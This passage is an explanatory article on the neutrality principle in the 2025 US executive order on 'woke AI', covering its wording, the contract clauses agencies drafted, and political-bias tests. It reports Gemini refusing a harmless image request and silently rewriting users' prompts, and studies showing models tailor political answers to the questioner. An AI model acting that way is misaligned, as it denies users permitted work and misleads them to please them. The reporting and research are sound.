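# Ideological neutrality: the second "Unbiased AI Principle" in the US order on "woke AI"

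## What the order says about neutrality

Ideological neutrality is one of two requirements, along with truth-seeking, that US federal agencies must apply when they buy large language models. Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets out both as the "Unbiased AI Principles". Officials have since reworded the neutrality principle more than once, so this section starts with the original text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

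An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct how agencies use the powers and money Congress has already given them, but it cannot make new law for companies or private citizens, and a later president can revoke it. This order therefore works through purchasing. The government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, and by the time of the signing xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. A company that wants such contracts has a reason to meet the government's terms even where no statute requires it. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, compared the order with China's direct regulation of chatbots and called it a "softer but still coercive route", in an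 Associated Press story that ran as The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025).

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that answers prompts in ordinary language after developers train it on very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on LLMs. Developers shape a model's answers by choosing the training text, paying people to rate sample answers, and adjusting the model further in a stage known as fine-tuning. A developer or deployer can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything and that the user does not ordinarily see. A political slant can enter at any of these points, sometimes without anyone intending it.

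The order names one ideology to keep out, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). In workplaces and universities, the phrase usually refers to programs for recruiting and supporting people from underrepresented groups. The order gives it a wider meaning for AI, which includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how the races and sexes appear in a model's outputs, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory (a school of legal thought that locates racism in laws and institutions), "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. This last item covers ideas, while the others cover conduct, so a model might "incorporate" the concept of unconscious bias merely by explaining it accurately to someone who asked.

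The order also describes DEI in section 1, which sets out the order's purpose, rather than among the definitions in section 2. Section 2 doesn't define "ideological", "partisan" or "neutral" either, and the word "woke" appears only in the title. David Sacks, the White House adviser who led the drafting with Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios. Critics have emphasized this candid remark because naming a single dogma is arguably taking a side.

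### The wording of the principle

The truth-seeking principle requires LLMs to answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis, and to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The neutrality principle also has two sentences. The first applies to the model and has no exceptions. LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". The second applies to the developer, who "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

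The order's text does not settle what it means for a model to "manipulate" a response. The word ordinarily implies a purpose, and in that sense a model manipulates a response only if somebody has arranged for it to do so. On that reading, the sentence adds very little to the ban on developers that follows it. The word could instead describe a result, so that any answer tilted toward a dogma counts, whatever the cause, and a vendor could fail without having done anything on purpose. The lead-in to the principles weighs somewhat against this second reading, because agencies are to buy LLMs "developed in accordance with" the principles, which directs attention to how a company built its model.

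The word "intentionally" narrows the developer's duty considerably. It excludes any leaning that a model picks up from its training text without anyone choosing it. *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Brin, Google's cofounder, said in early 2024 that the company did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and that this was not intentional. He added that deep testing of any text model, including ChatGPT and Grok, would turn up answers that feel far left. If that is right, Gemini could lean left without Google breaching the developer's duty. The order also has no rule for cases where a company deliberately writes an instruction but fails to foresee the answers it yields, or discovers an accidental leaning in testing and releases the model anyway.

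The exception is easier to apply where the user has prompted the judgment. A user who asks for a speech against gun control may have one. "Readily accessible" is harder to interpret. It more plausibly refers to what shaped the answer, such as an instruction or policy that the user would otherwise never see, than to the answer itself. If being able to read the judgment in the answer were enough, any openly partisan answer would qualify, and the rule would have little effect. Even on the more plausible reading, some material is more accessible than other material. A system prompt on a public web page is more accessible than one in a contracting officer's files, which members of the public who use a chatbot on an agency's website cannot see.

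Section 4 directs the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidance that lets vendors meet the neutrality principle's requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing the system prompt, specifications (a developer's written account of how the model should behave), evaluations (test results) or other relevant documents. Where practicable, agencies are not to demand model weights, the numbers that training produces and that companies guard closely. The guidance must also allow for technical limitations and give vendors latitude in how they comply. The resulting memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lists system-level prompts among the things an agency may ask about.

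The principle does not explicitly require transparency. It forbids a kind of encoding but makes an exception, and section 4 treats the exception as though it were the rule. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, drew the natural conclusion in The Star that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda", only an undisclosed one. An essay in the conservative magazine City Journal takes a stricter view, that companies may adopt whatever ideology they like but the government will buy only software committed to neutrality. Chilson's reading is more persuasive for the sentence about developers, since a vendor that published a partisan system prompt for every user to read would seem to satisfy it. But an agency could still reject the model under the sentence about models, because disclosure does not make a slanted tool neutral.

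### The three incidents

Section 1 recounts three incidents to show why the principles are necessary, without naming any company. Gizmodo's *Can 'MechaHitler' Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test?* traced all three to Gemini, which seems right for two and likely for the third.

In one example, a "major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Accounts on X were circulating such pictures from Gemini by the morning of February 21, 2024, when The Daily Dot's *Why Google's new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence* (2024) reported on them. Google paused the generation of images of people the next day. Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said that Google designs its image tools "to reflect our global user base" and would adjust them for historical subjects, according to Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks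 after launch as complaints surge*. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to return a range of people for requests such as someone walking a dog, but the tuning failed to exclude cases that should plainly not show a range. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, the chatbot rewrote users' requests to add diversity to the images.

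Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, called this "100% intentional" in a remark quoted by The Star, while Raghavan wrote, "This wasn't what we intended." They are talking about different things. Google meant to diversify its pictures of people but did not mean to produce a Black George Washington. If the first intention is enough, and if diversifying pictures is an ideological judgment at all (Google presented it as a service to customers around the world), then the incident fits the order's sentence about developers rather well, because Google deliberately rewrote requests where users would not ordinarily see the change. Had Google displayed the rewritten request, the exception might have applied, but the pictures would have been just as false. The truth-seeking principle deals with that error more directly.

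The refusal to celebrate white people's achievements traces back to tests reported in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*. Reporters asked Gemini for images celebrating the diversity and achievements of various racial groups. It supplied them for Black, Native American and Asian people. For white people, it responded that it was "hesitant" because media representation had "overwhelmingly favored White individuals". Krawczyk replied that Gemini was "missing the mark". Raghavan said the refusals occurred because the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and had misclassified harmless prompts as sensitive.

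However, the order attributes this refusal to "another AI model", which would normally mean a different one from the model that altered the Founding Fathers. That other model may be Microsoft's Copilot. In a follow-up test of four chatbots, Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* found that Copilot also met the request for every group except white people, for whom it replied that the prompt was "too vague". Meta's chatbot complied for all groups. ChatGPT illustrated white achievement with planets, books and a DNA helix, but no people. Microsoft did not respond to the reporters. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the order, repeats the order's other two incidents but omits this refusal.

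Whichever model it was, the unequal treatment is easy to recognize because only the race in the request changed. Intent is harder to establish, given Google's account of an overcautious model. The incident also helps test what "readily accessible" means. Gemini showed the user its reasoning, while Copilot showed almost none. If showing a judgment in the answer were enough to make it readily accessible, Gemini's lecture would be permissible and Copilot's curt message might not be. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that result.

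The third complaint concerns text. On February 24, 2024, an X user called The Rabbit Hole posted Gemini's reply to the question of whether it is okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse; The New American reproduced the post. To misgender someone is to refer to them as a gender other than their own. Gemini answered no. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024) reports that it then called the question "a complex one" with "no easy answer", a qualification the order leaves out. *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*, by the BBC's technology editor, Kleinman, reports a less qualified reply, that misgendering her would "never" be acceptable, and notes that Jenner had no objection in the circumstances.

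Google never explained this answer specifically. The closest it came was a staff memo, printed in Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), in which chief executive Sundar Pichai called biased responses in both text and images "completely unacceptable". More than three months later, three Republican senators, including J.D. Vance, complained in a letter (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024) that Google had still made no public statement about Gemini's text outputs.

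Truth-seeking hardly applies here, because the question is a moral one. The answer does take a side, so it arguably violates the sentence about the model. It is doubtful that anyone at Google intentionally encoded that judgment. The Daily Dot reported that Grok, which Elon Musk promoted as an anti-woke alternative, gave a nearly identical answer when a user asked it the same question. This suggests that both models absorbed a slant nobody designed, although the evidence is a handful of screenshots, and other users got more nuanced replies from Grok.

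It is also the only one of the three incidents that clearly involves an LLM as the order defines it, a model that generates "natural-language responses to user prompts". The order's best-known example of biased AI, Gemini's image feature, may fall outside the mandatory part of the order because it produced pictures and ran on a separate model, Imagen 2. One could reply that a language model rewrote the requests and composed the refusals. Section 4 also directs OMB to list factors for deciding whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI, and Vought tells agencies to use the guidance for image, voice and multimodal tools "where practicable".

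### Whom the order binds

The order binds executive and military departments, independent establishments in the executive branch and wholly owned government corporations. It does not restrict what Congress, the courts or the states buy. It places no direct duty on AI companies, but they take on obligations when they sign a federal contract, which must include the principles and make the vendor liable for certain costs if it breaches them. Citizens and rival companies cannot sue to enforce the order, because section 5 says it creates no enforceable right.

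The order does not change the rules for the private market. Section 1 says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what private models do, and a company may sell one version of a model to agencies and another to everyone else. It is unclear whether companies will maintain two versions, and some experts foresaw wider effects on the industry, as the title of Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) indicates.

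Section 4 also calls for exceptions, "as appropriate", for LLMs in national security systems, a statutory category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. The category depends on what a system does, not which agency owns it, so the order still covers a chatbot that the Defense Department buys for routine office work. Vought's memo exempts national security systems from its requirements but encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work, and models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source license, although agencies should still check these models against the principles before use.

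## How the principle became contract terms

The neutrality principle binds a vendor only through the wording that officials put in its contract. To compare versions of that wording, suppose a vendor publishes its model's system prompt on its website, and the prompt includes an instruction to use inclusive language, such as "chairperson" instead of "chairman". An agency employee who has never read the prompt asks the model for a notice of a committee meeting, and the draft uses "chairperson".

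Under the order's own wording, publishing the prompt would probably satisfy the rule for developers. But an official who considers inclusive language part of DEI could still reject the model under the sentence about models.

### The OMB memo

Vought's memo of December 11, 2025 repeats the principle almost word for word, including the exception for judgments that the user prompted or can readily access, but omits "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". The omission probably changes little in law, since the memo carries out the order and cannot amend it, but it matters more for drafting. If a contracting officer copies the memo's version, the clause won't name any dogma, and someone will have to decide whether a word like "chairperson" reflects one.

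Most of the memo concerns paperwork. Agencies must request four things from every LLM vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles.

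None of these has to include the system prompt, which is on a longer, optional list for agencies that want more assurance. That list also includes the vendor's content filters, the results of its bias tests (including tests with prompt pairs, which the next section explains) and any changes a reseller has made to another company's model. Vought suggests that agencies may need these additional documents for chatbots that serve the public.

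The vendor in the example has already published its prompt, so it would have no trouble with either list. The longer list also covers tools that let an agency add its own instructions to the vendor's. An agency that disliked "chairperson" could perhaps tell the model to write "chairman" and keep the product.

The memo required agencies to include contract terms on the principles in any LLM solicitation or order issued after its date. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and do so before using an option to extend one. By March 11, 2026, they had to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a process for reporting outputs that violate the principles. The employee in the example could therefore complain to the agency as well as to the vendor.

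Agencies should also label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment". Roughly, a requirement is material if it is important enough to affect whether the government would award the contract or pay the bill. The label helps agencies justify terminating a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It could also increase vendors' legal risk under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment.

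National security systems are exempt. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so agencies could still have to comply with it after the memo's guidance on how to do so has expired.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Energy Department went further than OMB had asked. Its Acquisition Letter 2026-05, issued on May 8, 2026, repeats OMB's wording in its definitions, but under the attached contract clause, a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for something else.

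Unlike the order's rule for developers, this wording also covers unintended leanings. "Viewpoint" is also much broader than "dogma". The clause allows a slanted answer only after "a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", so disclosing the slant is no longer a defense.

The vendor in the example therefore has a problem. The employee did not ask for inclusive language, and a system prompt applies to every conversation, so its effect is systematic. The vendor's best argument would be that "chairperson" is house style and expresses no viewpoint. Many people would disagree, and the clause includes no way to settle the disagreement.

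A more serious problem is that "viewpoint" is so broad that neutrality can conflict with the same clause's requirement for factual, grounded answers. A model that accurately summarizes the evidence for human-caused climate change puts the opposing viewpoint at a disadvantage. The sensible reading is that following the evidence does not count as favoring a side, but the clause does not state this or rank truth-seeking above neutrality.

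The Department of Energy's vendors must test for ideological bias, check their compliance again every year, and supply on request any system prompts that materially affect the model's behavior. If the department finds a material failure, it may send a written notice that gives the vendor a set period to fix the problem at its own expense. The vendor in the example would fix it by deleting one line. After that period, the department may withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history, or terminate the contract. The order also directs agencies to charge a vendor that fails to comply for the cost of removing its model after termination, but the clause has no term on these decommissioning costs.

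The clause binds subcontractors at every tier. It does not cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department cited the difficulty of applying the policy to research and promised further guidance.

### GSA's March draft

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the government can order from, so its terms affect far more purchases than a single department's. On March 6, 2026, five days before OMB's deadline, GSA released a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of the draft was about protecting government data, but paragraph (i) contained both principles.

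The draft again named the dogma, this time writing it out as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It applied to AI systems generally and left out the exception for judgments that the user prompted or could readily access. It also moved the ban on encoding judgments from "developers" to "the Contractor", which may be a reseller that had no part in building the model. The draft partly offset these changes by requiring contractors to make only "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, but it did not define that phrase.

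This version is the worst for the vendor in the example. Somebody wrote the instruction deliberately, the draft named inclusion as part of a dogma, and publishing the instruction did not excuse it. The vendor could still argue that it had made commercial efforts to comply, but not very convincingly, because deleting the line would take a minute.

GSA also reserved the right to test a system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. It could use its own benchmarks and did not have to disclose them. It could suspend a system until the contractor fixed the problem, and a contractor that lost its contract for violating the principles would owe "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no upper limit.

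Another paragraph, which barred an AI system from refusing requests because of the company's "discretionary policies", fits poorly with neutrality. One way to keep a model neutral is to have it decline to say which candidate deserves to win an election, but that is a discretionary policy.

The draft met strong opposition. TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, argued that contractors would have to maintain "a parallel, government-only product." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the "anti-Woke" requirements "technologically incoherent" in *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), though it gave more space to the rule against refusals. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

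### The June revision

GSA published a new draft on June 17 and invited comments until August 3. Its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether formal rulemaking would follow. The draft dropped the rule against refusals and the reference to DEI. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which the contractor "must not intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" through training data, fine-tuning, reference material that the system looks up, "system prompts" or other settings.

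The draft was less pointed politically but stricter legally. Pullin and colleagues noticed that GSA had dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors simply had to "ensure" compliance. The removal of DEI helps the vendor in the example, but almost every other change hurts it. The draft now lists system prompts among the forbidden methods, and the quoted passage has no exception for published prompts. The case would depend entirely on whether a preference for "chairperson" is an ideological judgment.

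GSA softened the penalties, however. It would now have to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contracting officer would cap decommissioning liability at a percentage of the contract's value. GSA would also have to disclose any benchmarks it relied on to take action against a contractor.

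GSA received more than 75 comments, and many of the companies objected that the clause held them responsible for models they did not make. Palantir, whose software platform gives customers access to other companies' models, called this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" and urged GSA to withdraw the rule altogether (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir also argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a rule for the whole government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, wrote that companies providing access to others' models cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality".

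Three Republican senators had complained to GSA about the same burden on June 11, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The alliance added that a contractor usually cannot make a model's developer accept federal terms. This objection is strong when the slant comes from training, which a reseller cannot redo, but weaker when it comes from the system prompt, which a company building a product on another's model can often write itself.

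The alliance also argued that "nonpartisan" and "neutral" are too vague to turn into technical measures, and that companies cannot design a product to pass tests they are not allowed to see. It claimed that the draft contradicted itself, because it required contractors to reduce bias while the neutrality principle seemed to rule out filtering a model's outputs. That claim seems overstated, since the draft banned partisan judgments, not filters, though choosing what to filter may well involve such a judgment.

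Civil-society groups were more worried about political misuse. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Upturn. According to the summary in EPIC (2026), undefined standards and the government's own benchmarks would together give officials wide discretion over which models comply, and developers might feel pressure to adjust their models to suit a particular administration. The groups wanted GSA to delete the principles and keep the draft's privacy and security protections.

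The Business Software Alliance asked for more modest changes: a duty reduced to "commercially reasonable efforts", widely accepted benchmarks instead of secret ones, and no liability for decommissioning costs.

### The final clause

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking is finished. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions, prioritizes "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledges uncertainty.

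This is a weaker version of the truth-seeking principle. It shortens the order's "historical accuracy" to "accuracy", and the sentence no longer includes a separate requirement to be truthful. None of these duties corresponds to the neutrality principle.

The principle survives mainly as something the government can test for. GSA kept its right to run automated assessments for "unsolicited ideological content". According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, contractors must also supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer lists those principles. They have seven days to report any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs.

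The vendor in the example no longer breaks an explicit rule by telling its model to write "chairperson". But a government test might flag the inclusive language as unsolicited because the employee did not ask for it, whether or not the vendor had published the prompt. The government could then suspend the model "at any time", whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.

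Termination for cause would be harder to justify, since the contractor must ordinarily have broken a term of the contract. If an agency did terminate for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs could not exceed 25% of the affected order's value.

The Business Software Alliance thus got close to the standard of effort it wanted, along with a limit on liability, but the government kept its own tests. GSA also partly addressed the complaint about responsibility. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and a prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. A GSA spokesperson credited stakeholder feedback for the revisions. The timing fits, but criticism alone cannot explain the whole sequence of changes, because GSA had made the neutrality duty stricter after the first round of comments.

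Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" and said the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the shorter text left less opportunity for "political weaponization", although an official might still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

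EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing for bias but objected to pairing it with "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean "very different things to different people". This vagueness is the most serious concern, because the government can suspend a model without showing that the contractor broke a rule.

Even with the final clause, the order and OMB's memo still require agencies to include neutrality terms in their contracts. A department that orders through a GSA contract may therefore have to add its own terms. GSA's wording could also change again. GSA scheduled the clause to be added to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts with thousands of vendors, on November 6, and formal rulemaking is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

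### The Pentagon's templates

Other departments have kept the principle in their purchasing rules. The Department of Housing and Urban Development cites the order and both principles in its announcement of Acquisition Instruction 26-02. On October 20, the day after GSA's clause became mandatory, the Defense Department followed with a memo from John Tenaglia, its principal director for pricing and contracting policy.

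Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that Tenaglia told acquisition leaders that they must comply with the White House directives but left much of the wording to them. The memo came with three templates. The first is a form on which the office that needs the AI selects the disclosures it wants from vendors. The second is solicitation language listing the documents vendors are to submit, and the third is language for the contract itself. The military services and other parts of the department may tailor the language to the context and risk of each purchase. An Army office could conceivably write terms that rule out the "chairperson" prompt while a Navy office bought the same model with the prompt intact.

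## Testing whether a model is politically neutral

Neither the order nor Vought's memo sets a test for neutrality or a score that a model must reach. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who measures political slant in models, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration "doesn't yet offer guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias". Agencies and vendors therefore have to choose a test themselves, and the choice matters because a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

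### What "neutral" could mean

A neutral model could be one that treats both sides equally, declines to take sides, reflects public opinion or follows the evidence. These definitions can lead to different answers to questions such as whether human activity is warming the climate and whether the United States should keep the death penalty.

On the climate question, a model that follows the evidence answers yes. A model that declines to take sides sets out the case for and against without answering, which misleads the reader about how strong each case is. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "both-sidesism". A model that reflects public opinion weights doubters by their share in the polls, so its answer changes when the polls do. A model that treats both sides equally misleads in the same way as one that declines to take sides if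 equal treatment means equal space, but it answers yes if equal treatment means holding both sides to the same standard of proof.

Evidence can help with parts of the death penalty question, such as cost, but it cannot settle whether the state should execute people. It seems reasonable for a model to lay out the arguments and leave that choice to the user. A model that reflects public opinion would lean toward keeping the penalty. Schaul notes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, that Gallup has found majority support for it for decades. Equal treatment requires a model to write equally good speeches for both sides, but it doesn't determine how the model should reply when a user asks which side is right.

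A sensible test would therefore separate factual questions from value questions before scoring the answers. People will disagree about how to classify some questions, and many involve both facts and values.

The conflict between neutrality and truth-seeking, which the Energy Department's clause leaves unresolved, may extend beyond individual questions like the one about the climate. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Suyash Fulay and others that training for truthfulness itself pushes models to the left. If that holds generally, a vendor that works harder on the order's first principle, truth-seeking, could do worse on its second, neutrality.

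### How a prompt-pair test works

A prompt-pair test measures whether a model treats opposing political sides equally. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes an automated version in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The tester picks a disputed topic and writes two requests that differ only in political side, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic health care policy and a request for one defending the Republican alternative. The model answers each request separately. A grader, usually another LLM, then checks whether the two answers are equally helpful and well supported, whether each acknowledges opposing views, and whether the model refused either request. The tester averages the results over all the pairs.

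Suppose a tester runs four pairs, which produce eight answers.

| Topic | Answer to the left-leaning request | Answer to the right-leaning request | Even-handed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Full essay | Full essay | Yes |
| Abortion | Full essay with a counterargument | Full essay with a counterargument | Yes |
| Gun control | Full essay | Three bullet points and a counterargument | No |
| Immigration | Refusal | Full essay | No |

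The model is even-handed on two of four pairs (50%). It acknowledges opposing views in three of eight answers (37.5%) and refuses to answer in one (12.5%).

The 50% score does not show which side the model treated worse. In this example, the model treated the right worse on guns and the left worse on immigration. If it had treated the right worse on both, the score would still have been 50%, but the model would be much more partisan. An agency that wants to detect a partisan model should therefore ask for the failures broken down by side.

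The method also misses any slant that affects both answers equally. For example, it would not catch the previous section's system prompt, which makes a model write "chairperson", because the word would appear in both essays.

### The developers' own results

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with nine task types ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic considered these four roughly level. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Fortune (2025) linked the evaluation to pressure on AI companies from the new federal purchasing rules.

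Anthropic designed the test, ran it on its own models and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, so it had an obvious conflict of interest. It did publish the prompts and grading instructions, and it had GPT-5 regrade a sample. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent but weaker evidence that it is right, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The largest gap between the graders concerned Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

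The test setup also affects the results. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its consumer website, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. Businesses that build on Claude can write their own instructions instead. An agency would therefore learn more from testing the product it is buying than from reading the developer's published score.

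Anthropic has continued to run the test on new models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, it reported that the model scored within about a percentage point of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 and refused 4.7% of requests.

OpenAI took a different approach in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year. It scored answers one at a time. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One conservative version of a question about the border begins, "Our country is being invaded". The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

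- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI's test scores bias from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so zero would be an unrealistic pass mark. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

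OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That rate is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. An agency chatbot that answers questions about immigration would get a larger share of political questions, so its rate could be higher.

### What outside researchers found

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford asked Americans to compare the slant of 24 models' answers to questions on 30 political topics, with the models' names removed. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. Respondents considered Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most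 slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

Perceived slant is an imperfect measure because people can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. But Democrats saw the same lean, so the result is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance.

In June 2026 the Post asked six newer models the researchers' questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for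 Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%.

OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the one-sided Gemini answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context. This is a good objection, because the 30-word limit allows about one long sentence, and a model that brief may drop the other side's case first. The Post asked each question five times and got fairly stable results, but repeating the questions doesn't address the effect of the limit.

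Some of the questions are also poor tests of balance. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favor. It is odd to count that as evidence of Gemini's neutrality. The Decoder notes that some of the test's right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested something closer to the public-opinion standard. They gave six models 1,540 survey questions from the Pew Research Center and compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Each model's answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57% to 63% of the questions.

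The next test used the 500 most partisan questions and changed only how the user introduced themselves. With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of these questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The shift to the left was smaller partly because the models were already near the top of the scale.

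The models also tended to classify an unidentified questioner as a researcher or pollster, and on a sample of very partisan questions they predicted 75% of the time that this person wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that ordinary bias tests partly measure how a model adapts to the tester. They acknowledge that models' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable, but the effect of the Republican introduction does not depend on those accounts. That effect suggests that the same model could appear left-leaning in a government test that uses questions without an introduction and right-leaning to a conservative employee. A test that averaged over many kinds of users might even place such a model in the center, although its answers would be tailored to please each user.

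### Why a model's results differ

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, looked for biased wording that a simple comparison of helpfulness would miss. They asked models to praise and criticize 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, then compared the answers' use of 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats. In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticize Christianity and gave a long list of harms. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to criticize specific doctrines and movements.

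They also ran Anthropic's public set of prompt pairs. The Post's investigation included four of the models they tested, so readers can compare the results. The framing column below shows how similarly a model wrote about the two sides. Higher is better in the first two columns.

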